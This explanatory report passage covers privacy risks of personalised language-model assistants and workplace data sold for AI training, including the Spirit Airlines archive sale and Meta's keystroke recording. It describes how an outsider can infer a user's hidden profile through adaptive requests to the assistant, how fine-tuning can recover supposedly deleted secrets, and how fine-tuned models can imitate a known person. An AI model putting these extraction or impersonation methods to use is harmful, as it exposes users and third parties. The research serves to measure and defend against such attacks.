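*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) tested how much an outsider could learn this way. The attacker was someone the assistant was supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or service provider. The attacker could make ordinary requests and see the replies, but could not ask about the user's profile or get into the account. The researchers' program looked for choices the requests had left open, formed possible explanations for them, and checked those explanations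 against the assistant's later behaviour.

The researchers ran 48,969 tests on a language model connected to three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests per test. The main score, an F1 from 0 to 1, measured how well the attacker's conclusions matched statements of what the system held about the user.

| Method | F1 for recovering the profile | Score for predicting other choices |
|---|---|---|
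| The new method | 0.619 | 0.289 |
| Best earlier method | 0.100 | 0.147 |

Most of the earlier methods tried to extract stored text, which this attacker could not reach. The new method succeeded mainly because it chose requests based on earlier replies. On a smaller set of tests, it scored 0.651, compared with 0.281 for about the same number of requests in a fixed order. The first reply alone revealed almost nothing.

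Li and colleagues also tried the method on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0, loaded with the histories of invented users. Within three requests, it averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best earlier method. In one case, a request for little-known places in Iceland produced suggestions that suited photographers, which revealed the user's hobby. Each service had only 20 test cases, all chosen because the service had definitely kept the information, so the result doesn't show how much a typical user would expose.

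All these systems used memory rather than weights trained on the user. But the method relies only on visible choices, so an adapter that shaped those choices could expose its user in the same way. This would do the most harm in a negotiation, where Tomas could profit from learning that Ines usually accepts a second offer.

Two defences that screened individual replies gave limited protection, and the attack still recovered about 65% and 90% as much as it did without them. A stricter defence compared each choice with the one an unpersonalised assistant would have made, and withheld choices that revealed too much. This reduced recovery to just under 40% of the undefended level, but it also made the assistant less useful. On one set of tasks the assistant scored 0.48, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the other two defences. This loss is hard to avoid because the choices that reveal Ines's preferences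 are often the ones that serve her.

### Training on the user's own device

Training on a phone keeps the user's history away from the provider, just as Panza's volunteers kept their mail from the researchers. Geyko and colleagues found that this privacy need not make the adapter much worse. Adapters trained on an iPhone raised accuracy in predicting film tags by 12.0 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for those trained on a server.

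Training on the phone mostly takes time and battery. The phone heated up and lost about half its speed, most of it within minutes, and pausing to let it cool made training slower overall. The app also had to stay open with the screen on. Training on a history of 987 product reviews drained a full battery when it was little more than half finished. Users with long histories use the most time and battery, and they also tend to have the most to gain. In the film-tag test, the eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while those with fewer gained between 0 and 4. Film tagging was the only one of the seven tasks where personal training helped much.

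The shared model that the phone starts from still depends on other people's records. Federated learning can improve that model without collecting those records, because phones train locally and send only the changes in their weights to a server. But those changes can expose the training text. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) examines such attacks and concludes that adapters create new weaknesses. Keeping everything on the phone avoids this problem, but does not protect against someone who steals the unlocked phone or learns about the user from how the assistant behaves.

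### Differential privacy for a whole user

Differential privacy limits mathematically how much a person's data can affect the result of training. The user-level version protects all of a person's records together. Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, state the condition as

P[A(S) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε × P[A(S′) ∈ B] + δ

A is the training method, S and S′ are any two collections of records that differ only in one user's data, and B is any set of possible results. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose a result would occur 1% of the time with someone else's records in place of Ines's. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 means it can occur at most 2.7% of the time with hers. At an ε of 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the formula sets no limit in this example.

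To provide user-level differential privacy, the training program usually caps how far each user's data can shift the weights in one step, then adds random noise. Most research instead protects individual examples, as Ganesh and Charles (2025) note in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*. This gives weaker protection to someone who contributes many examples. By the simplest bound, protecting each email at an ε of 1 protects a person with 100 emails only at an ε of 100.

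The noise makes the model worse. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, on Enron emails. Perplexity rose from 19.5 without protection to 28.5 at an ε of 8 and 35.2 at an ε of 1. For book summaries, with each book protected as if it were a user, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 at an ε of 8. Newer methods have narrowed the gap, but in *DP-SelFT*, Wu (2026) still calls the loss from private fine-tuning substantial.

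The condition conflicts with the purpose of a model of one person, which is a more basic problem than noise. It requires training on Ines's mail to give nearly the same result as training on a plumber's. The usual test of whether a model is personal is to swap in someone else's history, and under this condition the swap would change almost nothing.

Snedeker and colleagues avoid the contradiction by dividing the model in two. A server trains the shared part with differential privacy and sends it to everyone. Each user then trains a small personal part and never shares it. They proved error limits for linear regression, a much simpler model than a language model. The error due to privacy is proportional to 1/(n²ε²), where n is the number of users, so ten times as many users reduce it a hundredfold. The personal part adds an error of about k/m, where k is how many numbers describe a user and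 m is the number of records each user has. Other people's data can't reduce that error. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the personal part, so Ines would still need to keep hers secret.

Protecting single examples could still be useful inside a personal adapter. It would limit what the adapter retained from Tomas's one email about his daughter, but let it learn habits that appear in hundreds of Ines's replies. The protection would weaken if Ines quoted his email in several other messages.

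### Limiting access and deleting the model

A provider can make some attacks harder by returning only text and withholding the model's probabilities. The 2023 user inference score needs those probabilities, so it wouldn't work directly on such a service, but developers would also lose them for comparing models or measuring uncertainty. *Separable Expert Architecture* requires encryption, access controls and retention limits for stored personal adapters. None of these measures stops Tomas from learning about Ines through ordinary dealings with her assistant.

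In *Separable Expert Architecture*, researchers at Microsoft AI tested deletion on four synthetic users, each with files that held an adapter and other personal settings. After deleting the files, they compared the model's outputs with those of a version that had never been personalised. The outputs counted as equivalent in 82% of cases for one of the two models tested and 89% for the other.

Those percentages are weak evidence of whether personal information remained, because they depend on how much random variation the test allows. With a stricter limit, the pass rates were 24% and 17%, and with a looser one, they were 97% and 99%. The better reason to trust the deletion is that the shared weights were never trained on the users' data. The deletion doesn't cover backups, stolen copies, or the original emails.

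When a model's weights are shared, attackers can use fine-tuning as well as rephrased questions to recover private information that seems to have been removed. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) examines a fine-tuning attack in which the attacker trains a new adapter on generated text and needs no real private records. A company could therefore remove someone's data, find in tests that the model no longer reveals it, and still release a model that does so after further training.

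If each user's data trains only a separate adapter, the shared model can't improve from users' corrections. A provider that wants to protect privacy and improve the shared model has to train it on people's data in some other way, perhaps with differential privacy, and accept the loss of quality.

### Imitating a known person

Someone with Ines's sent mail, or an adapter trained on it, could write to her clients in her name. In the small Panza test, acquaintances were only slightly more likely to suspect emails from a personal model than real ones. Larger studies have used well-known writers, whose published work is easy to obtain.

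In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser tested whether people could tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on his works. They asked Dennett and the model ten questions. For each question, participants had to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five, four of which came from the model, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, and 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. A group of 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

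GPT-3 dates from 2020, and newer models imitate better when trained on one author. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this with imitations of 50 award-winning authors. Trained writers and language models wrote the imitations, and readers compared them without knowing who had written each one. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations for faithfulness to the author's style. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts strongly preferred its imitations. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages. The test compared imitations with each other, not with the authors' own writing.

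Novelists and philosophers leave far more text than most people, which makes them easier to imitate. But a client reading an email from Ines has no reason to suspect a fake and no real version to compare it with, so experiments that warn people about imitations may overstate how often they would notice one in practice. To be convincing, a fraudulent email also has to go beyond style and mention the right project and amount. An impostor is more likely to get those details from the mailbox than from an adapter.

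### Persuading a person with their own data

Personal information could also help someone change a person's mind. The results of two large experiments published in 2025 seem to conflict on how much it helps.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 900 people in the United States had short online debates on social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would move towards the opponent's view were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a person without them. When one of these two opponents was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 in 64% of cases. Neither GPT-4 without the facts nor people with them were clearly more persuasive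 than people without them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model. The researchers personalised the conversations in several ways, including giving the model information about the participant and training it to tailor its arguments. Each had an effect of less than one point on a 100-point scale. Training models specifically to persuade had a much larger effect, making them up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more so. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

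The results conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues' 81% comes from comparing GPT-4 that had personal data with people who had none, so it combines the effect of the data with any general advantage GPT-4 had in debating. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personalisation, which isolates its effect better, and their sample was large enough to measure small differences. Their unpersonalised models could still respond to whatever participants revealed during the conversation, so the additional information may have made less difference.

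Neither experiment gave the model a full behavioural history, which might show which arguments had worked on Ines before, or that she agrees to most things late on a Friday. But more data might not help. In the Columbia study of digital twins, hundreds of survey answers predicted people's responses hardly better than basic demographics did. Both persuasion experiments also concerned opinions on public questions, while most people who wanted to exploit Ines's inbox would have a narrower aim, such as getting her to pay a false invoice. For that, knowing that she owes Tomas money this week would help more than knowing her personality.

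## The use of employees' records at Spirit Airlines and Meta to train AI

When an assistant learns from Ines's inbox, she at least gets to use it. Employees' records can instead train a general AI system that someone else owns and that the employees may never use. Its developer wants examples of how people answer customers, fix computers and settle invoices, so that the system can do that work for anyone. It doesn't need to predict what any one employee will do. In 2026, Google bought such examples from Spirit Airlines, which was bankrupt, and Meta began collecting them from its own staff.

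### The sale of Spirit's archive

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, filed for bankruptcy in August 2025, months after emerging from an earlier bankruptcy (Yamat, *Spirit Airlines files for bankruptcy again*, 2025). It stopped flying on 2 May 2026. Ten days later, six former employees sued on behalf of about 17,000 people who had lost their jobs (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Spirit Airlines Workers Bring Class Suit Over Abrupt Layoffs*, 2026). They said that Spirit had not given the 60 days' notice that federal law requires.

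On 14 August, Google won an auction for Spirit's internal data with a $10 million bid. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) cites a court filing by one of Spirit's investment bankers, who counted about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams chat messages. TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines* lists other items, including 80,000 email accounts, 20.6 million items from a document-sharing system, more than a million timecards and 175,658 employee records dating back to 1986. Spirit excluded passengers' profiles and frequent-flyer data from the sale.

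Under the first version of the deal, described in Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026), a court-appointed ombudsman would oversee the removal of identifying information from the archive before Google received it. Google promised never to intentionally re-identify anyone, and any company that bought access from it would have to accept the same terms.

The Association of Flight Attendants, a union with about 5,500 members who had worked at Spirit, objected within days. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that the union complained the protections did not adequately cover sensitive information. According to Jalopnik's *Google Bid $10 Million For Spirit Airlines' Corporate Data To Train AI*, the union argued that the terms relied on consumer protection law, which doesn't cover workers' confidentiality, and that an AI system might re-identify people by linking the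 archive with other databases.

The ombudsman reported on 5 October that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. But Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) points out that her review did not cover employees. This is because US bankruptcy law defines personal information, for this kind of review, as details that people give a company to obtain a product or service for personal use. That definition includes a passenger's address but not a flight attendant's sick note.

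That month, EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, filed a brief supporting the union, and 121 members of Congress asked Google and Spirit to halt the deal. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November. In return, Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, would have to review the rest after de-identification. Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November and found that the procedures complied with data protection law. Smalley's figures for emails and Teams messages match those in the banker's filing.

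Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026) calls the agreement a historic win for worker privacy. Because of the agreement, the judge didn't have to rule on the union's objection, which raised novel legal questions, according to experts in Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*. Employees of other bankrupt companies can ask for the same terms, but no ruling entitles them to any.

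### Removing people from 600 million messages

De-identification begins with removing direct identifiers such as names, addresses, phone numbers and employee numbers. In a payroll table, these are in labelled columns, which a program can delete. They can appear anywhere in an email, including the signature, a forwarded message or a scanned attachment, and may take the form of a nickname that only colleagues would recognise.

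The remaining details can still identify someone when combined. *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that almost 1,000 people lost jobs at Spirit in Las Vegas. Suppose half were flight attendants, and a message without any names shows that its writer was one. If the message also mentions returning from parental leave in March, and 1% of the flight attendants did so, only about five people could have written it. A complaint about a particular flight might narrow those five to one. A former colleague could identify the writer from memory, and a stranger could try to do so using social media posts.

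Writing style is another clue to an employee's identity. In Panza's tests, 75 to 100 emails were enough to train a recognisable imitation of someone's writing, and Spirit's archive averages about 1,250 emails per account. Someone with other samples of a former employee's writing might therefore be able to find that person's messages, although this would be harder among tens of thousands of accounts than in those small tests.

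Whoever prepares the data also has to decide how to replace names. If "Maria" becomes "Person 4,071" throughout the archive, a model can follow who asked for what and who did it. But all of Maria's messages stay linked, so one message that reveals who she is exposes her as the author of the rest. Giving her a new code in every conversation would protect her better, but it would make long projects much harder to follow, and those projects are part of what developers of office agents want their models to learn from.

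The union objected that employees could be identified from their records. It also argued, in the filing quoted by AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, that a disciplinary letter or a request for leave remains sensitive even without the employee's name. The November agreement deals with this by excluding whole categories of record. This is fairly easy in a personnel system but harder in chat, where people also discuss their health and disciplinary hearings.

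If one message in 1,000 mentions a health problem, the archive contains 600,000 such messages, and a filter that catches 99% of them would miss 6,000. The assessor would then have to read about 100,000 random messages to expect to find one that the filter missed, so reading a sample is unlikely to reveal the missed messages. Searching for particular words or testing the filter on planted examples would work better.

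Google's promise not to re-identify anyone adds some protection because it binds the company even where the filter fails, but it doesn't bind someone who steals the data. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that every copy, licence or breach of such a dataset gives someone another chance to connect the details.

### Recording staff at Meta

Spirit's employees wrote their messages years before anyone thought of selling them to an AI company, whereas Meta collects data from its staff specifically for training. In April 2026, Meta told staff it was installing software on US-based employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). The software also takes occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta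 employees became training data*. Meta calls the programme the Model Capability Initiative.

It runs on a list of work-related apps and websites. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the list covers hundreds of sites, including Google, LinkedIn, GitHub and Slack, and that US staff cannot opt out.

Meta wants to build agents that can operate a computer. According to LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a spokesperson said this requires real examples of people doing things like navigating drop-down menus. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in a memo quoted by Platformer that he expected agents to eventually do most of the work, with people guiding and checking them.

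An email archive mostly contains finished work. Recordings also show the steps, such as which file someone opened first and how they recovered from a mistake. LongNAP learned from similar screenshots, but the phone's owner was the one who might benefit. Its labelling program did better when it also had a log of clicks and key presses, which may explain why Meta would want both screenshots and a log.

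Keystrokes can reveal more than anything an employee chooses to send. They could include a password, or an angry reply to a manager that someone typed and then deleted. Meta says that it has safeguards for sensitive content and won't use the data in performance reviews, but Platformer found deep concern among staff, several of whom called the programme "dystopian" in internal messages. The promise about reviews doesn't help employees who worry that they are training their replacements, and Bosworth's memo gives some grounds for that worry.

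The programme covers only computers used by US-based staff, so it excludes Meta's employees in Europe, but their words can still enter the data. If an employee in California has a Slack conversation with a colleague in Dublin on the screen, a snapshot may capture both sides, much as Ines's inbox contains what Tomas wrote.

### The market in company archives

Most sales of employees' records are far smaller than Spirit's. Failed startups have long sold their equipment and code, and some now also sell their chats, emails and documents. Forbes' *AI’s New Training Data* reports that cielo24, a captioning company, sold 13 years of its records when it closed, including jokes from its Slack channels.

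The records are useful for training because together they show a problem and how it was solved. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report in a Chinese financial newspaper, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The support ticket describes the problem, the engineers discuss possible causes on Slack, an email explains the solution, and GitHub, a service for storing code, contains the fix.

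Such a lesson can be turned into a practice environment, or "gym", for reinforcement learning. The data company Surge AI buys archives for this purpose. An agent could receive the ticket, search an imitation of the company's files and attempt a repair, and a program could reward it if the login then worked. The agent would learn from its own attempts, without having to reproduce what the employees wrote. This may protect their privacy better, since models trained with reinforcement learning stored none of the planted secrets in small-scale tests by Tan and colleagues. Google has said that it will use Spirit's data for AI model training, which could mean either method.

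Published prices vary widely, partly because they are for different things. The table combines figures from WIRED, as summarised in Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026); figures from MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026); Forbes's price range, as given in heise online's *Lucrative internal data*; and figures from the Chinese report.

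| Seller | Material | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines | Emails, chats, documents, code and employment records | $10 million | Court approved the sale |
| A crypto startup | Code | About $25,000 | Sold |
| The same startup | Files and messages from Google, Notion, Figma and Slack | Probably about $15,000 | Payment pending |
| Companies that have shut down | Slack archives, emails, code and other data | Typically $10,000 to $100,000 | Sold |
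| Warmly, a startup that HubSpot was acquiring | Chats, files, code records and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 | Owner refused |
| Companies that brokers approached | Documents, emails, Slack messages and support tickets | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Sales pitches |

One of the brokers' emails mentioned a possible $2 million, but this was a sales pitch, and the completed startup sales in the table brought in far less. The companies the brokers approached may also have had larger archives than those startups.

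The trade is growing quickly. SimpleClosure, which winds down failed startups, began brokering data sales in April 2026 and had handled more than 150 deals by October. Protege, which helps companies prepare data for sale, handled at least $100 million of transactions in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Its chief executive says that AI companies have already collected most of the public internet and now need records of real interactions between people.

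It is less clear how much those records improve a model. MIT Technology Review notes that no company has released tests comparing real workplace data with the alternatives. One academic paper, ProAgentBench, found that a model learned more from real examples of computer work than from generated ones, but it tested one narrow task and used recordings made for research, not old emails. Nick Heiner, who leads the work on gyms at Surge AI, says that one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if the conversations are varied and deep enough. Buyers may therefore pay for many messages that teach a model very little.

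### What the law allows an employer to do

In the United States, an employer generally owns its work accounts and the records in them. Federal law lets a company read the messages on its own email system, and many employers tell staff not to expect privacy there. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor quoted by MIT Technology Review, believes employers should get express consent before selling workers' data, but says no federal law bans such sales.

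A sale can still risk breaching other duties, because an archive may contain clients' trade secrets, patients' details or another company's files. The lawyer Greg Ewing called this kind of data "legally radioactive". If Tomas's firm closed and sold its mailbox, the buyer would get everything Ines had sent him, including her prices, and she would have no say unless a contract or some other law protected it.

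European law protects the person described in the data, so owning an account doesn't necessarily entitle an employer to use the data in it. Consent is usually a poor legal ground for using employees' data under the GDPR, because European regulators have long doubted that people can freely refuse a request from their employer. An employer planning a programme like Meta's would more likely rely on its legitimate interests. It would then have to show that it needed to record keystrokes and that doing so was fair to employees, which is hard. National employment laws may add conditions, such as consulting a works council.

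The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but its test for anonymity is strict. The test covers every means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, including combining the data with other sources. An archive with the names removed could still be personal data if the Las Vegas example worked in practice.

Lawmakers in the US state of Washington have proposed a stricter rule, the Worker Data Privacy Act, which would prohibit employers from selling workplace records even after de-identification (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Mary Fosse, the bill's sponsor, says that state law currently lets employers treat workers' messages like scrap metal. Wilkins describes the bill as aimed at employers' own AI models as well as other companies', so it might also restrict programmes like Meta's.

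The bill had not passed as of early December 2026. An earlier bill to regulate how Washington employers collect data about workers' activity did not pass the state's House of Representatives, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2026, according to Williams Kastner's *Washington Advances Bills Regulating Employer Use of AI and Electronic Monitoring*.

### Who gains and who objects

Google responds to the privacy objections by saying it never wanted personal information from Spirit. This is plausible, because an agent learning to reschedule a crew doesn't need the crew's names. Buyers can also argue that many people would benefit from agents that understand real office work. Ines might one day get help with a disputed invoice from a model trained on thousands of them. The strength of that argument depends on how much the data helps, and no company has published evidence of that.

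Creditors want a bankrupt company to sell everything it can, and an archive that nobody needs any more seems an easy thing to sell. According to Novaknown, Google's $10 million goes first to the lenders who funded Spirit's bankruptcy. Former employees owed more than a set amount in wages come after them, so they could in principle benefit from a good price but may receive little. The money would come to about $590 each if it were divided equally among the 17,000 people who lost their jobs.

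After the auction deadline, the data company Micro1 made a bid that was better on both price and privacy. It offered $12.5 million and promised to leave out sensitive employment material and destroy the raw records once it had processed them. Spirit kept to its deal with Google because the auction had closed. Creditors have a reason to respect such deadlines, because bidders may offer less if a late bid can undo the result. Here, the deadline cost them $2.5 million, and the union had to negotiate for protections that Micro1 had already offered.

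The founder of a failed startup can sell its archive to recover money for investors. A healthy company can sell its archive for revenue, and one person involved in the pitches that WIRED reviewed expects such sales to become a more common source of income than advertising. EPIC argued in its brief to the court, quoted in The Seattle Times' *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*, that this incentive would lead employers to collect as much data as possible and keep it indefinitely. Many companies now delete old messages to limit what a lawsuit or a hacker could expose, but an offer to buy those messages gives companies a reason to keep them.

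Workers mainly object that they wrote to colleagues to do their jobs, and someone else now decides what to do with the messages and keeps the proceeds. Ajunwa's proposal would give them a say, but an employee who fears losing a job may agree to anything. Spirit's flight attendants did better by negotiating together. Most American workers have no union to negotiate for them, so Cherika Carter of the Washington State Labor Council wants a law that covers everyone. A complete ban would protect people who can't safely refuse, but it would also rule out a sale that a company's staff might welcome if they received a share of the money.
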